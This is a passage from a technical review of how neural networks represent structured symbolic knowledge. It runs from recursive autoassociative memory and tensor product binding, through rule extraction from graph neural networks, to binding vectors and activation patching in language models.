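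This approach loses less of first-order logic than SHRUTI, because it keeps function symbols and can reuse rules, but it is less reliable. A fixed number of binders limits the length of proofs, and the network can get stuck in a state that is not a proof but that no small change improves. Besold and colleagues also report that networks with loops, such as these, can oscillate, and they describe them as "doomed to be incomplete" even for proofs of limited length. The constraints need not be built in by hand, because a learning rule can adjust the weights whenever the network settles in a state that violates one. The network learns what a valid proof looks like this way, but it does not learn rules about families from raw data.

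A binder means different things at different times, so interpreting the network requires following the pointers as well as labelling the units once. Following them is easy in principle, because every pointer leads to a named symbol or to another binder.

### Compressing a tree into a fixed vector

Jordan Pollack's recursive autoassociative memory (RAAM) takes nearly the opposite approach. It has no named units in its code and learns a vector for each term through training. Terms are trees with a function symbol or pair at each branching point and simple symbols at the ends.

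Bader and Hitzler work through a tree with two branches, (A B) and (C D). Each symbol is a vector of four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A. The network takes two vectors as input, compresses their eight numbers into four hidden activations, and is trained to reproduce the eight numbers as output. The hidden activations for (A B) are the code R₁, and those for (C D) are R₂. The network then takes R₁ and R₂ as input and produces R₃, which represents the whole tree. To recover the tree, one puts R₃ into the hidden layer, reads out R₁ and R₂, and decodes each in the same way.

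The same weights are used at every level, and in principle a vector of fixed length can represent a tree of any size. In practice, decoding has to stop when it reaches a symbol, but a slightly inaccurate vector such as (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) could be either the symbol A or the code for another branch. Errors can also accumulate, because each level decodes the imperfect output of the one above.

According to Bader and colleagues, Yvonne Kalinke found in extensive tests published in 1997 that neither RAAM nor its derivatives could safely store and recall terms of depth greater than five. The even/odd program would therefore get no further than about the number 5. Bader and Hitzler mention a version modified for deeper structures, but it had yet to be shown useful.

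With finite precision, a fixed number of hidden units can represent only a limited number of trees. A full tree of depth five has 32 ends, so with four possible symbols at each end there are 4³² = 2⁶⁴ such trees. Four hidden units with 16 bits each have exactly 2⁶⁴ states, so even a perfect code for these trees would leave no state for any other tree. Depth six would need twice as many bits. This calculation doesn't explain the 1997 results, which may have had more to do with training, but better training can't remove the limit.

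### Binding by multiplication

In RAAM, nobody knows in advance how the network will combine two vectors. Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* specifies the combination mathematically. Each structure consists of roles and the fillers that occupy them, both represented as vectors.

Let john = (1, 0) and mary = (0, 1). Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) for both loves(john, mary) and loves(mary, john), so we can't tell from the sum who loves whom.

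Now let the roles be lover = (1, 0) and loved = (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. Each row belongs to an entry of the filler and each column to an entry of the role. Adding the products for the two role-filler pairs gives

- loves(john, mary) = john ⊗ lover + mary ⊗ loved = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
- loves(mary, john) = mary ⊗ lover + john ⊗ loved = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

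The two facts now have different codes. To find the lover in the second fact, we multiply each row by the vector for *lover*, entry by entry, and add up the products. The first row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The result, (0, 1), is the vector for Mary.

In this example the vectors are local, so each of the four units stands for one person in one role. Smolensky's method also works with distributed vectors. Suppose *loved* is (0.6, 0.8) instead, which overlaps with *lover*. Then loves(mary, john) becomes [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]]. Reading it with the vector for *lover* gives (0.6, 1), which is Mary plus 0.6 times John. The error of 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors, as Smolensky's formula predicts for vectors of equal length. Reading with (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with *lover* and 0 with *loved*, removes the error and gives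 (0, 1) again.

Smolensky proved that such exact reading is possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles. With more roles than units, the code still works approximately, but the errors grow as more roles are filled. The trade-off resembles the one in superposition.

He also showed that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data were special cases of tensor products, including many that had a separate group of units for each role. If all the units are linear, the local and distributed versions of a network behave the same way, because an invertible linear transformation converts one into the other.

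For 1,000 people, the local version of the *loves* code needs 2,000 units, one for each person in each of the two roles, instead of one for each of the million atoms. But like basic SHRUTI, it can hold only one such fact at a time. Adding the codes for loves(john, mary) and loves(mary, john) gives the same result, [[1, 1], [1, 1]], as adding the codes for loves(john, john) and loves(mary, mary).

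Smolensky discusses solving the analogous problem with pairs of letters by defining roles according to their context. Here, John would fill the role "lover of Mary" instead of "lover". This keeps the two facts separate, but local vectors would require a unit for every person in every such role, which again means a million units, one per atom. Distributed vectors could reduce this to 10,000 units, with 100 numbers for each person and 100 for each role, but the facts would then interfere with one another.

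### Nesting and compression

Nested facts make tensor products large. In "John knows that Mary loves Bill", the filler of one role is itself a table, so binding it to that role multiplies the size again. If a filler has n numbers and a role has m, the deepest part of a structure with d levels needs n × mᵈ units. With two roles at each level, giving each possible position at that depth its own group of n units would take the same number. Tensor products therefore organise such groups systematically, but they don't reduce the number of units that deep structures need. Representing terms of unlimited depth exactly would take infinitely many units.

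Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, compress the table to the length of the original vectors. They use circular convolution, which adds up the entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edge instead of storing every entry, as a tensor product does. For example, the table [[a, b], [c, d]] becomes the vector (a + d, b + c).

In the example with local vectors, loves(john, mary) becomes (2, 0) and loves(mary, john) becomes (0, 2), so these two facts remain distinct. But loves(john, john) and loves(mary, mary) have different tables, [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 1]], and both are compressed to the same vector, (1, 1).

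Long random vectors make such collisions unlikely. Reading a role then gives the right filler plus noise, and a separate memory compares the result with all known fillers and picks the closest. With two bindings in the sum, the noise is about as long as the filler, but it points in a random direction, and in a space of 1,000 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to every known filler.

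A rough calculation for nested structures uses full trees of depth d, with two roles at each level. Every filler is a random vector of 1,000 numbers with length about 1. If reading a role recovers its own filler exactly, all the noise comes from the other 2ᵈ − 1 leaves. The readout is then about 1 for the correct symbol and about 0 for any other, with a typical error of √((2ᵈ − 1)/1,000).

| Depth | Units for the deepest level of a tensor product | Units with compression | Typical readout error |
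|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,000 | 1.01 |

At depth ten, the error is as large as the signal. Keeping the error constant would require about twice as many units for each further level, the same rate of growth as for tensor products. For full trees, compression therefore reduces the number of units by a large constant factor but doesn't remove the exponential growth. For terms such as s(s(s(0))), the number of units required grows only in proportion to the depth, because each level adds one symbol.

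The calculation also assumes different role vectors at each level. Convolution ignores order, so if every level used the same role vectors, "the first part of the second part" would have the same code as "the second part of the first part".

Comparing readouts with known fillers works well for single symbols, of which there are finitely many. It can't work for all the terms of a language with function symbols, because there are infinitely many and no memory could hold them. Besold and colleagues count Plate's method among the few early ones with distributed codes, and say that such methods typically lose information and can do little processing.

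### The dispute over constituent structure

Smolensky began this work in response to a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn that connectionist models were unsuitable as theories of the mind. As Besold and colleagues summarise their position, a model of cognition must build complex representations from simpler ones, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts, and its processes must be sensitive to this structure.

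Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was that thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. But in a network with one unit for each thought, nothing connects the two, so someone could be able to think one and not the other. A network could avoid this by implementing a symbolic system, but they argued that the symbolic system would then be the theory of the mind, and the network would only explain how that system is implemented.

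Tensor products answer the complaint about structure because the same four vectors can produce [[1, 0], [0, 1]] or [[0, 1], [1, 0]], depending on which filler is bound to which role, and one can recover the fillers exactly. Smolensky also rejected the idea that networks should merely implement symbolic programs, because he expected such networks to be "just as brittle" as the programs. He wanted symbolic structures to describe the information in a network, while the processing acted on whole patterns at once.

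With the local role vectors, a network could apply a rule such as "likes(Y, X) if loves(X, Y)" just by exchanging the two columns of the table. A single layer of fixed weights can do this without first extracting either person, and the same exchange is correct for every pair of people. A mapping between roles therefore represents the rule's variables, much as connections between arguments do in SHRUTI.

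Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not really present when the network represents the whole, so they can't cause anything. They also argued that tensor products don't force a network to be systematic, because one could also build a network that represents only one of the two facts.

The objection about causes seems to depend on what counts as a part. With local vectors, the unit for John as lover is active whenever the network represents the whole fact. No single unit stands for John as lover when the vectors are distributed, but a later layer can still respond to his role through a fixed weighted sum of the units' activities.

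The objection about systematicity is stronger. Suppose each person has a local vector and an ordinary layer learns the rule about liking from examples. An example about John and Mary changes only the weights from their units, so the network learns nothing about a person who never appears in training. If each person's vector is spread over the same ten numbers, examples with about a dozen people can be enough to determine the weights for everyone else. Using the same weights for every row of the table would have a similar effect. Systematic behaviour therefore depends on the vectors and on how the network shares its weights, and tensor products alone don't guarantee it. Here a distributed code helps a network apply a rule to new objects, whereas Bader and colleagues treated such codes mainly as an obstacle.

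### Tensor products in trained networks

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky tested whether ordinary training produces anything like tensor products. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to compress short sequences of digits into a vector and then reproduce them. They then chose a set of roles, such as first, second and third position, and fitted filler and role vectors so that the sum of their products, after a linear transformation, came close to the network's vector.

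A close fit alone would be weak evidence, because small errors could distort the information the network needs. The researchers therefore gave the fitted vectors to the part of the trained network that reproduces the sequence. With suitable roles, that part still produced the right digits in most cases, so the fitted vectors contained the information the network used.

They obtained a very different result with four models that had learned to represent ordinary sentences. A simple sum of word vectors already approximated these models' codes well, and adding more elaborate roles improved the approximation only slightly. Such a sum is the code that gives (1, 1) for both loves(john, mary) and loves(mary, john). The models could apparently perform their training tasks mostly without recording who did what to whom.

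In their 2026 experiments, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues made the same kind of substitution, replacing the vectors of trained networks with vectors from an explicit symbolic formula. Their results make it more plausible that training can produce structured codes without anyone building them in. But researchers have to propose the roles in such tests, so a poor fit may only mean that they chose the wrong ones. A good fit on structures of limited size also does not show whether the network would handle deeper ones. Handling deeper structures is the harder requirement for a first-order language with function symbols, and the calculations above suggest that a network of fixed size and precision can meet it only up to some depth.

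## Extracting first-order rules from graph neural networks

Researchers can now extract rules with variables from some trained graph neural networks and prove that the rules are correct. A graph neural network takes as input a graph of any size, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. In 2007, Bader and colleagues left open how to extract rules from networks whose input encoded a whole infinite interpretation.

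Running a graph network on a list of facts requires first turning the facts into a graph. Each constant becomes a vertex, each two-place predicate becomes a type of edge, and each one-place predicate becomes a channel, which is a position in each vertex's list of activations. With *doctor* as the first channel, the first activation at Ann's vertex is 1 if doctor(ann) is among the facts and 0 otherwise. The fact parent(ann, ben) becomes a *parent* edge from Ann to Ben.

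One-place atoms therefore have their own activations, but only for constants in the data. A two-place atom needs an edge only if it is true. For 1,000 people there are a million possible *parent* atoms, but at most 2,000 are true if nobody has more than two parents.

A layer computes new activations for every vertex v:

x′ᵥ = f(b + A·xᵥ + Σ_c B_c · Σ_u x_u)

Here xᵥ is the list of activations at v. The inner sum adds the lists of all vertices u reached from v by an edge of type c, and the outer sum runs over the edge types. The matrices A and B_c and the list b hold the weights, and f is a function such as the rectifier. After the last layer, a threshold turns each activation into true or false.

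Suppose a network has two channels, *doctor* and *proud*, and one edge type, *parent*. A copies both channels. B has a weight of 1 from a child's *doctor* channel to the parent's *proud* channel and 0 elsewhere, b is zero, and the threshold is 1. The facts are parent(ann, ben), parent(ann, cal), doctor(ben) and doctor(cal).

| Vertex | Activations (doctor, proud) | Sum over children | B times the sum | New activations |
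|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Ben | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cal | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The output contains the old facts and a new one, proud(ann). The layer has only ten weights, counting b, and it behaves like a rule:

```
proud(X) if parent(X, Y) and doctor(Y).
```

The network applies the same weights to every vertex, just as the rule applies to every value of the variable X, and the sum over children corresponds to Y. A thousand more people would add vertices and edges but no weights. An eleventh room in McCarthy's house would likewise add one vertex and its edges, and what the network had learned would apply to it immediately.

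### Rules that hold for every data set

The rules are written in Datalog, a rule language with variables and constants but no function symbols. Soundness is defined as for propositional rules, except that the inputs are data sets, which are finite sets of facts. T_N(D) denotes the set of facts that a network N outputs for a data set D. A rule r is sound for N if T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every D, and a program P is equivalent to N if T_P(D) = T_N(D) for every D.

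There are infinitely many data sets, so nobody can establish soundness by trying them all.

Non-negative weights solve this problem if the network combines neighbours by taking their sum or their maximum. Adding a fact then never lowers an activation, so it never removes a conclusion. The rule about proud parents can therefore be tested on just the smallest data sets to which it applies. These are {parent(a, b), doctor(b)} and, for the case in which X and Y are the same object, {parent(a, a), doctor(a)}. The network outputs proud(a) for both. Every data set to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of them, and the additional facts cannot lower the activations, so these two runs of the network prove the rule sound for all data sets.

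In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues used this property to prove that every such network has an equivalent Datalog program, under mild conditions on its activation function. The sum made this difficult because any number of children can contribute to it, while a rule can refer to only as many objects as it has variables.

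The threshold resolves the difficulty, because it ignores everything above a certain amount. If the weight in the example is 0.5 instead of 1, Ann needs two children who are doctors, and a third makes no difference to the output. In general, a layer never needs more than

(β − b) / (w × ε)

neighbours, rounded up, for each channel and edge type. Here β is the sum that has to be reached, b the smallest constant term, w the smallest positive weight and ε the smallest positive activation a neighbour can have. In the example, this gives (1 − 0)/(0.5 × 1) = 2. For several layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The equivalent rule needs an inequality to count to two:

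```
proud(X) if parent(X, Y) and parent(X, Z)
         and doctor(Y) and doctor(Z) and Y ≠ Z.
```

A network that takes the maximum can't count neighbours, so its rules need no inequalities.

In a network with L layers, the output at a vertex depends only on vertices at most L edges away. The relevant rule bodies are therefore trees of limited depth and branching. There are finitely many of these, so one can list all the candidate rules, test each and keep the sound ones. Applying the rules of the resulting program P once gives exactly the network's output. This reverses the 1994 construction, and the program has variables.

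The method's weak point is the length of the list of candidates. For a network with two layers of two channels each, one edge type and maximum aggregation, the bound in the theorem allows about 2.5 million different rule bodies. A third layer of the same size raises the bound above 10³⁶. Tena Cucala and colleagues wanted to show that extraction is possible in principle, and left a practical procedure to later work.

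They also proved a converse by showing how to build an equivalent network with maximum aggregation for every program of tree-shaped rules without inequalities. Each hidden channel in the network stands for one condition, such as "X has a child who is a doctor". The channels form a local code for conditions with variables, and this code works for any number of constants.

### Predicting relations

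The encoding described so far is seriously limited because a layer changes activations but not edges. The network can therefore derive proud(ann) but no new *parent* facts. Much of the practical interest is in deriving such two-place facts, because large databases are usually incomplete.

One remedy is to add a vertex for each pair of constants that occur together in some fact, with a channel for each two-place predicate. The network can then add a second relation between Ann and Ben, but it can't derive that Ann is Dan's grandparent unless some fact mentions Ann and Dan together. Adding a vertex for every pair removes this limit, but 1,000 constants then require about a million vertices.

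Another remedy is a scoring function, which computes a number from the final activations of any two vertices and predicts a relation between them if the number is high enough. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the soundness test to this design. In one common family of scoring functions, the score for a relation R is hᵀM_R t, where h and t are the two vertices' lists of activations and M_R is a matrix. If M_R has no negative entries, higher activations never lower the score, and the argument from the smallest data sets still works. The argument fails for scores based on the distance between h and t, because raising an activation can increase that distance.

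Even when the network scores every pair, it can't predict some relations correctly. Suppose the data contain two separate families with the same structure and labels. Activations describe a person's surroundings without identifying the person, so corresponding members of the two families have the same activations. If the network predicts that one grandmother is the grandparent of her grandson, it also predicts that she is the grandparent of the matching grandson in the other family.

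### What ordinary training produces

Ordinary training gives networks both positive and negative weights. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies R-GCN, a widely used graph network that sums messages from each node's neighbours and has unrestricted weights. Adding a fact can lower an activation in such a network, so testing a rule on the smallest data sets is no longer enough to establish whether it is sound.

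They therefore examined each output channel separately. A channel is *safe* if no negative weight can affect it, meaning that all its incoming weights are non-negative and those from unsafe channels are zero. The earlier test still works for safe channels. A finer analysis also covers some channels with negative weights, such as those where a negative weight multiplies an activation that can only fall when facts are added.

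A channel is *unbounded* if suitable extra facts can push its value down without limit. In the example, if training leaves a weight of −0.01 from a child's *proud* channel to the parent's, a rule for *proud* that requires five children who are doctors is unsound. The five children contribute 5 to the sum, but another 401 children who are proud and not doctors reduce it to 0.99, just below the threshold. Adding enough such children shows that any other rule for *proud* is unsound too, however many conditions it has. Morris and colleagues proved that no Datalog rule whose conclusion belongs to an unbounded channel is sound.

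The researchers trained two-layer networks ten times on each data set, using vertices to represent pairs of constants. Some data sets were standard benchmarks. Others came from LogInfer, a tool that adds the consequences of chosen rules to existing data, so the researchers knew which rules a network should find. The simplest rules had the form "S(X, Y) if R(X, Y)".

The networks trained in the ordinary way had no sound Datalog rules, because every output channel was unbounded on every data set. This was true even on a data set based on WordNet, a database of English words, where most of the correct answers followed from rules of the simplest form and the networks classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly.

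When Morris and colleagues set negative weights to zero after every training step, accuracy on the same data was 99.67%, and 98% of the inserted rules were sound. On data from Freebase, a large collection of general facts, only about half of the inserted rules of this form were sound. Non-negative networks had higher test accuracy on all three standard benchmarks. The largest gain was from 60.4% to 91.9% on the NELLv1 benchmark, but it should be treated with caution because the researchers had few usable examples for choosing the networks' thresholds.

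The finding about ordinary training is strong because it is proved for each trained network rather than estimated from examples. However, soundness is a demanding standard, since a single data set with 401 proud children is enough to refute a rule, even if nothing like it ever occurs. An ordinarily trained network may still follow the rule "S(X, Y) if R(X, Y)" on all realistic data. Morris and colleagues suggest looser definitions of soundness as future work, but the strict definition is the relevant one for a user who wants to reason with the rules on unfamiliar data.

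Forbidding negative weights is a disadvantage when the right answer depends on something being absent. To measure this effect, the researchers inserted both ordinary rules and rules such as "T(X, Y) if R(X, Y) and not S(Y, Z)". They also tried an intermediate method. After each pass through the training data, it sets the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels can no longer decrease when facts are added.

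| Training | Test accuracy | Inserted rules without "not" that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% |
| Small weights set to zero, share above 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| Small weights set to zero, share above 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| Small weights set to zero, share above 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

On a similar mixture, the networks without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of their predictions were correct. They had apparently learned the rules without the negated condition. The trade-off is much less clear on the standard benchmarks, where accuracy mostly rose as more channels became suitable for extraction.

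Other researchers give up the guarantee and aim for fidelity, as in much propositional extraction. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) take a simple type of graph network and compute, for each vertex, a minimal set of features enough to preserve the network's answer. They then train decision trees on these sets and extract rules from the trees. They report compact rules with high fidelity.

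### Networks that average their neighbours

Many graph networks average the activations of a vertex's neighbours instead of taking their sum or maximum. The mean can fall when the vertex gains a neighbour, even if every weight is positive. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied such networks with non-negative weights and found that some have no equivalent first-order program.

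A graph neural network can output U(a) exactly when at least half of a's neighbours have the property U, using a layer with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. First-order logic can't express this condition because a formula with n nested quantifiers can pick out at most n objects at a time. For example, the condition holds for a vertex that has 100 neighbours with U and 100 without it, but not for one that has 100 with U and 101 without it. No formula with 100 or fewer nested quantifiers distinguishes the two vertices. The same argument works for formulas with more nested quantifiers if the numbers of neighbours are larger.

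Individual rules can still be sound, but Morris and Horrocks proved that the sound ones are very limited. Their proof covers rules built from "and", "or" and conditions such as "X has at least three children who are doctors". Suppose that "proud(X) if parent(X, Y) and doctor(Y)" is sound for an averaging network. If Ann has one child who is a doctor and m children with no recorded properties, the rule applies, so the network must output proud(ann) however large m is. As m grows, the average over Ann's children approaches the average for a parent whose only child has no recorded properties. The network's functions are continuous and its threshold includes the boundary value, so it must output "proud" for that parent too. The condition about doctors is therefore unnecessary, and "proud(X) if parent(X, Y)" is also sound.

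The same argument removes every condition on a neighbour's properties. The remaining conditions concern only X itself and whether X has any neighbour of a given type. Each rule built from these conditions requires only one test run. For predictions about pairs, the rules reduce to the form "R₃(X, Y) if R₁(X, Y) and R₂(X, Y)", with any number of conditions. Even the symmetry rule "R(Y, X) if R(X, Y)" doesn't fit this form.

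Morris and Horrocks trained these networks five times on each of seven data sets and searched for sound rules, limiting rule length where the full search was too large. They did not count a rule if a shorter one already covered it. The data sets whose names begin with WN come from WordNet, and LUBM is an artificial data set about universities.

| Data set | Test accuracy | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
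|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN with simple rules | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN with symmetry rules | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN with mixed rules | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |

A network's accuracy is a poor indicator of how many sound rules it has. On the data with symmetry rules, the networks classified every test fact correctly but had almost no sound rules, because the rules used to generate the data can't be sound for them. In the 2024 experiments, networks that sum the values of neighbouring nodes had recovered all of these rules.

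The rules without conditions are absurd. One from the university data is that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace it to publications in this data set having no incoming edges, the kind these networks used. The networks presumably had to recognise publications from the constant term b alone, and with non-negative weights, they must predict for every vertex anything they predict from b alone. The average test accuracy of 91.5% did not reveal this problem. Other extracted rules reversed a correct pattern, so that graduate students counted as research assistants.

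They also showed how to construct a sound rule for any single prediction by describing everything around the vertex that could have influenced it. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Such a rule could be used to justify a particular answer, but it would help little in understanding the network as a whole.

### Which networks match which logics

Researchers have also asked what a type of graph network could compute with the best possible weights. The answers usually involve modal logics, whose formulas describe one vertex at a time. In basic modal logic, a formula can mention the vertex's own properties, combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and require that some neighbour satisfies another formula. In graded modal logic, a formula can also require at least k such neighbours.

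Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, compared the three ways of combining neighbours. If the network can differ for each graph size, maximum aggregation matches basic modal logic, the sum matches graded modal logic, and the mean matches ratio modal logic, which can require that at least a given fraction of the neighbours satisfy a formula. If one network must work for graphs of every size, only the result for the maximum holds without further conditions. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, started from particular fragments of first-order logic and designed networks to match them exactly.

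In *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Wałęga and Cuenca Grau proved that if adding vertices, edges or properties never turns a network's "yes" into a "no", then an equivalent network with non-negative weights exists, even if the original has negative ones. In principle, requiring non-negative weights therefore excludes only answers that depend on something being absent, such as "exactly three neighbours are doctors". This fits the 2024 experiments, in which accuracy fell mainly on data with negated conditions.

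All these networks have a fixed number of layers, so they can't follow a chain of *parent* facts of arbitrary length. Recurrent graph networks can, because they apply the same layer repeatedly. To find everyone with a doctor among their descendants, let a single channel start at 1 for doctors and 0 for everyone else. In each round, add a person's activation to those of their children and cap the result at 1. The information moves up one generation per round, as it does with these rules:

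```
reach(X) if doctor(X).
reach(X) if parent(X, Y) and reach(Y).
```

Without repeated rules, a formula for the same property would be infinitely long: X is a doctor, or has a child who is a doctor, or has a grandchild who is a doctor, and so on. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) proves that recurrent networks with real-valued activations and unrestricted arithmetic can express the same properties as a logic in which "or" can join infinitely many formulas of graded modal logic. Recurrent networks with finite-precision numbers match a weaker logic, which uses finite programs of repeated rules.

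Rounding explains part of the difference. Suppose numbers have two significant digits and a vertex counts its neighbours by adding 1 for each. The count reaches 100 and stays there, because 101 rounds back to 100. A network with finite precision can therefore count only up to some limit, provided it adds numbers in increasing order, as Ahvonen and colleagues assume. A network with real numbers and unrestricted functions can test whether the number of neighbours belongs to any chosen set of whole numbers. For some sets, no program can decide this, so no finite set of executable rules can describe the network.

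These extreme cases may matter little in practice. Ahvonen and colleagues also considered monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with statements about sets of vertices. The real-valued and finite-precision networks compute the same properties among those this logic can define, so a finite program exists for any such property that a real-valued network computes.

A finite program can still be unreadable. The proof for finite precision assigns a separate predicate to each possible state of a vertex. Two 16-bit channels have up to 2³² states (about four billion), and the construction gives none of them a meaningful name.

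A graph network works on finite data sets, so it avoids the infinitely many atoms in the 2004 work. But if it can run for any number of rounds, describing what it computes may require an infinitely long formula, which would make it "infinitary" in the logician's sense.

### The part of the 2004 question this answers

One can now, at least in principle, extract first-order rules from graph networks with non-negative weights and sum or maximum aggregation. One can test whether any given Datalog rule is sound for such a network, and each network has an equivalent Datalog program. For networks that average, one can test only a much smaller class of rules. Morris and colleagues got a negative result in every experiment on R-GCN with ordinary training.

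The even/odd program lies outside the guaranteed class because it has a function symbol, uses "not", and needs repeated application to reach its intended model. According to Schönherr and Lutz, a method from 2024 handles "not" for networks with maximum aggregation. The function symbol is a more basic obstacle, because these networks take only finite lists of facts.

Distributed codes were not the main difficulty. The soundness test, like the querying methods for propositional rules, doesn't require anyone to interpret the hidden channels. The ordinarily trained networks had no sound rules because extra facts could always cancel a conclusion, which can also happen with a local hidden code.

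## How language models bind names to attributes, and what probes recover

Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to determine which proposition it represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) points out that a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the proposition, we would not know whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for recovering both the propositions and the system's attitudes toward them.

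The long-term aim is a program that lists another system's propositional attitudes as they change, which Chalmers calls thought logging. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will win (with probability 0.8), and the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that accepts p arguably accepts "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only the active judgements, or only the most important ones.

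The dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders learn mostly stand for concepts. A few may stand for whole propositions, but Chalmers rules out an entry for every proposition. Suppose a dictionary has entries for Greg, Anna, Italy, Peru and living somewhere. The same five entries would be active for "Greg lives in Italy, Anna lives in Peru" and "Greg lives in Peru, Anna lives in Italy".

### Why new facts need binding

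A graph network receives its facts as a graph whose edges already connect the right objects. A language model receives only text and has to connect Anna with Peru itself. Its weights can't contain the connection if it first appears in that text, so the activations must contain it.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. Attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the question "Where does Anna live?" follows the two facts, the heads can draw on the activations at "Greg", "Italy", "Anna" and "Peru". Something in those activations has to mark Peru, not Italy, as Anna's country.

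Each token adds its own activations, so the space for facts grows with the text. Unlike Pollack's tree memory, the model doesn't have to compress everything into one fixed-length vector.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a tag to each name and each country. In the example, the activations would be

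- at "Greg": **greg** + **e₁**, and at "Italy": **italy** + **a₁**
- at "Anna": **anna** + **e₂**, and at "Peru": **peru** + **a₂**.

The words in bold stand for vectors that depend only on the name or the country. The tags **e₁** and **a₁** mark the first pair, whatever name and country it contains, and **e₂** and **a₂** mark the second. To answer a question about Anna, the model looks up the country whose tag matches hers.

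Smolensky needed tensor products to put a whole fact into one vector. In a language model, each word has its own activations, so a sum of two vectors is enough.

Researchers can't observe the tags directly, but they can estimate the differences between them. Feng and Steinhardt took 500 samples with varying names and countries, subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second, and averaged the results. The countries average out, which leaves **a₂** − **a₁**. Adding this difference at "Italy" and subtracting it at "Peru" should make the model answer that Greg lives in Peru.

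They tested this on LLaMA 30B with texts in which two people live in the capital cities of two countries. The table gives the share of answers that agree with the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries only | 0% | 3% |
| names only | 0% | 1% |
| names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so a result near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the account predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

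The tags also carry over between subjects. In prompts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 33% for guessing. Exchanging tags also worked for facts with three parts, such as a name, a country and a hobby. The effect was stronger in larger models.

However, the model mixes up tags that lie close together, and for some tasks it doesn't use tags at all. In a multiple-choice task, the model had to remember that C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive". Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and at the following space with activations from a text in which the letters were exchanged. This almost completely reversed the answers. If the model had been using tags, the replacement should have changed nothing, because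 "Negative" came first in both texts and so should have had the same tag. The model had apparently stored the letter together with the option, a mechanism they call direct binding.

### Three ways to find the country

Feng and Steinhardt studied texts with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists and found that models combine three ways of finding the answer to "Where does Anna live?"

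- Positional: Anna is in the second pair, so return the country from the second pair.
- Lexical: return the country from the pair that contains Anna.
- Reflexive: follow a pointer to Peru itself, which the model obtained earlier from Anna's name.

All three give Peru, so ordinary questions can't separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore ran the model on two texts and transferred the activations at the last token from one run to the other. With names and countries in place of their people and foods, the design looks like this:

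| Text | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Greg, Italy | Anna, Peru | Laura, Japan | Kevin, Chile | Kevin |
| Sending | Anna, Italy | Greg, Japan | Laura, Peru | Kevin, Chile | Greg |

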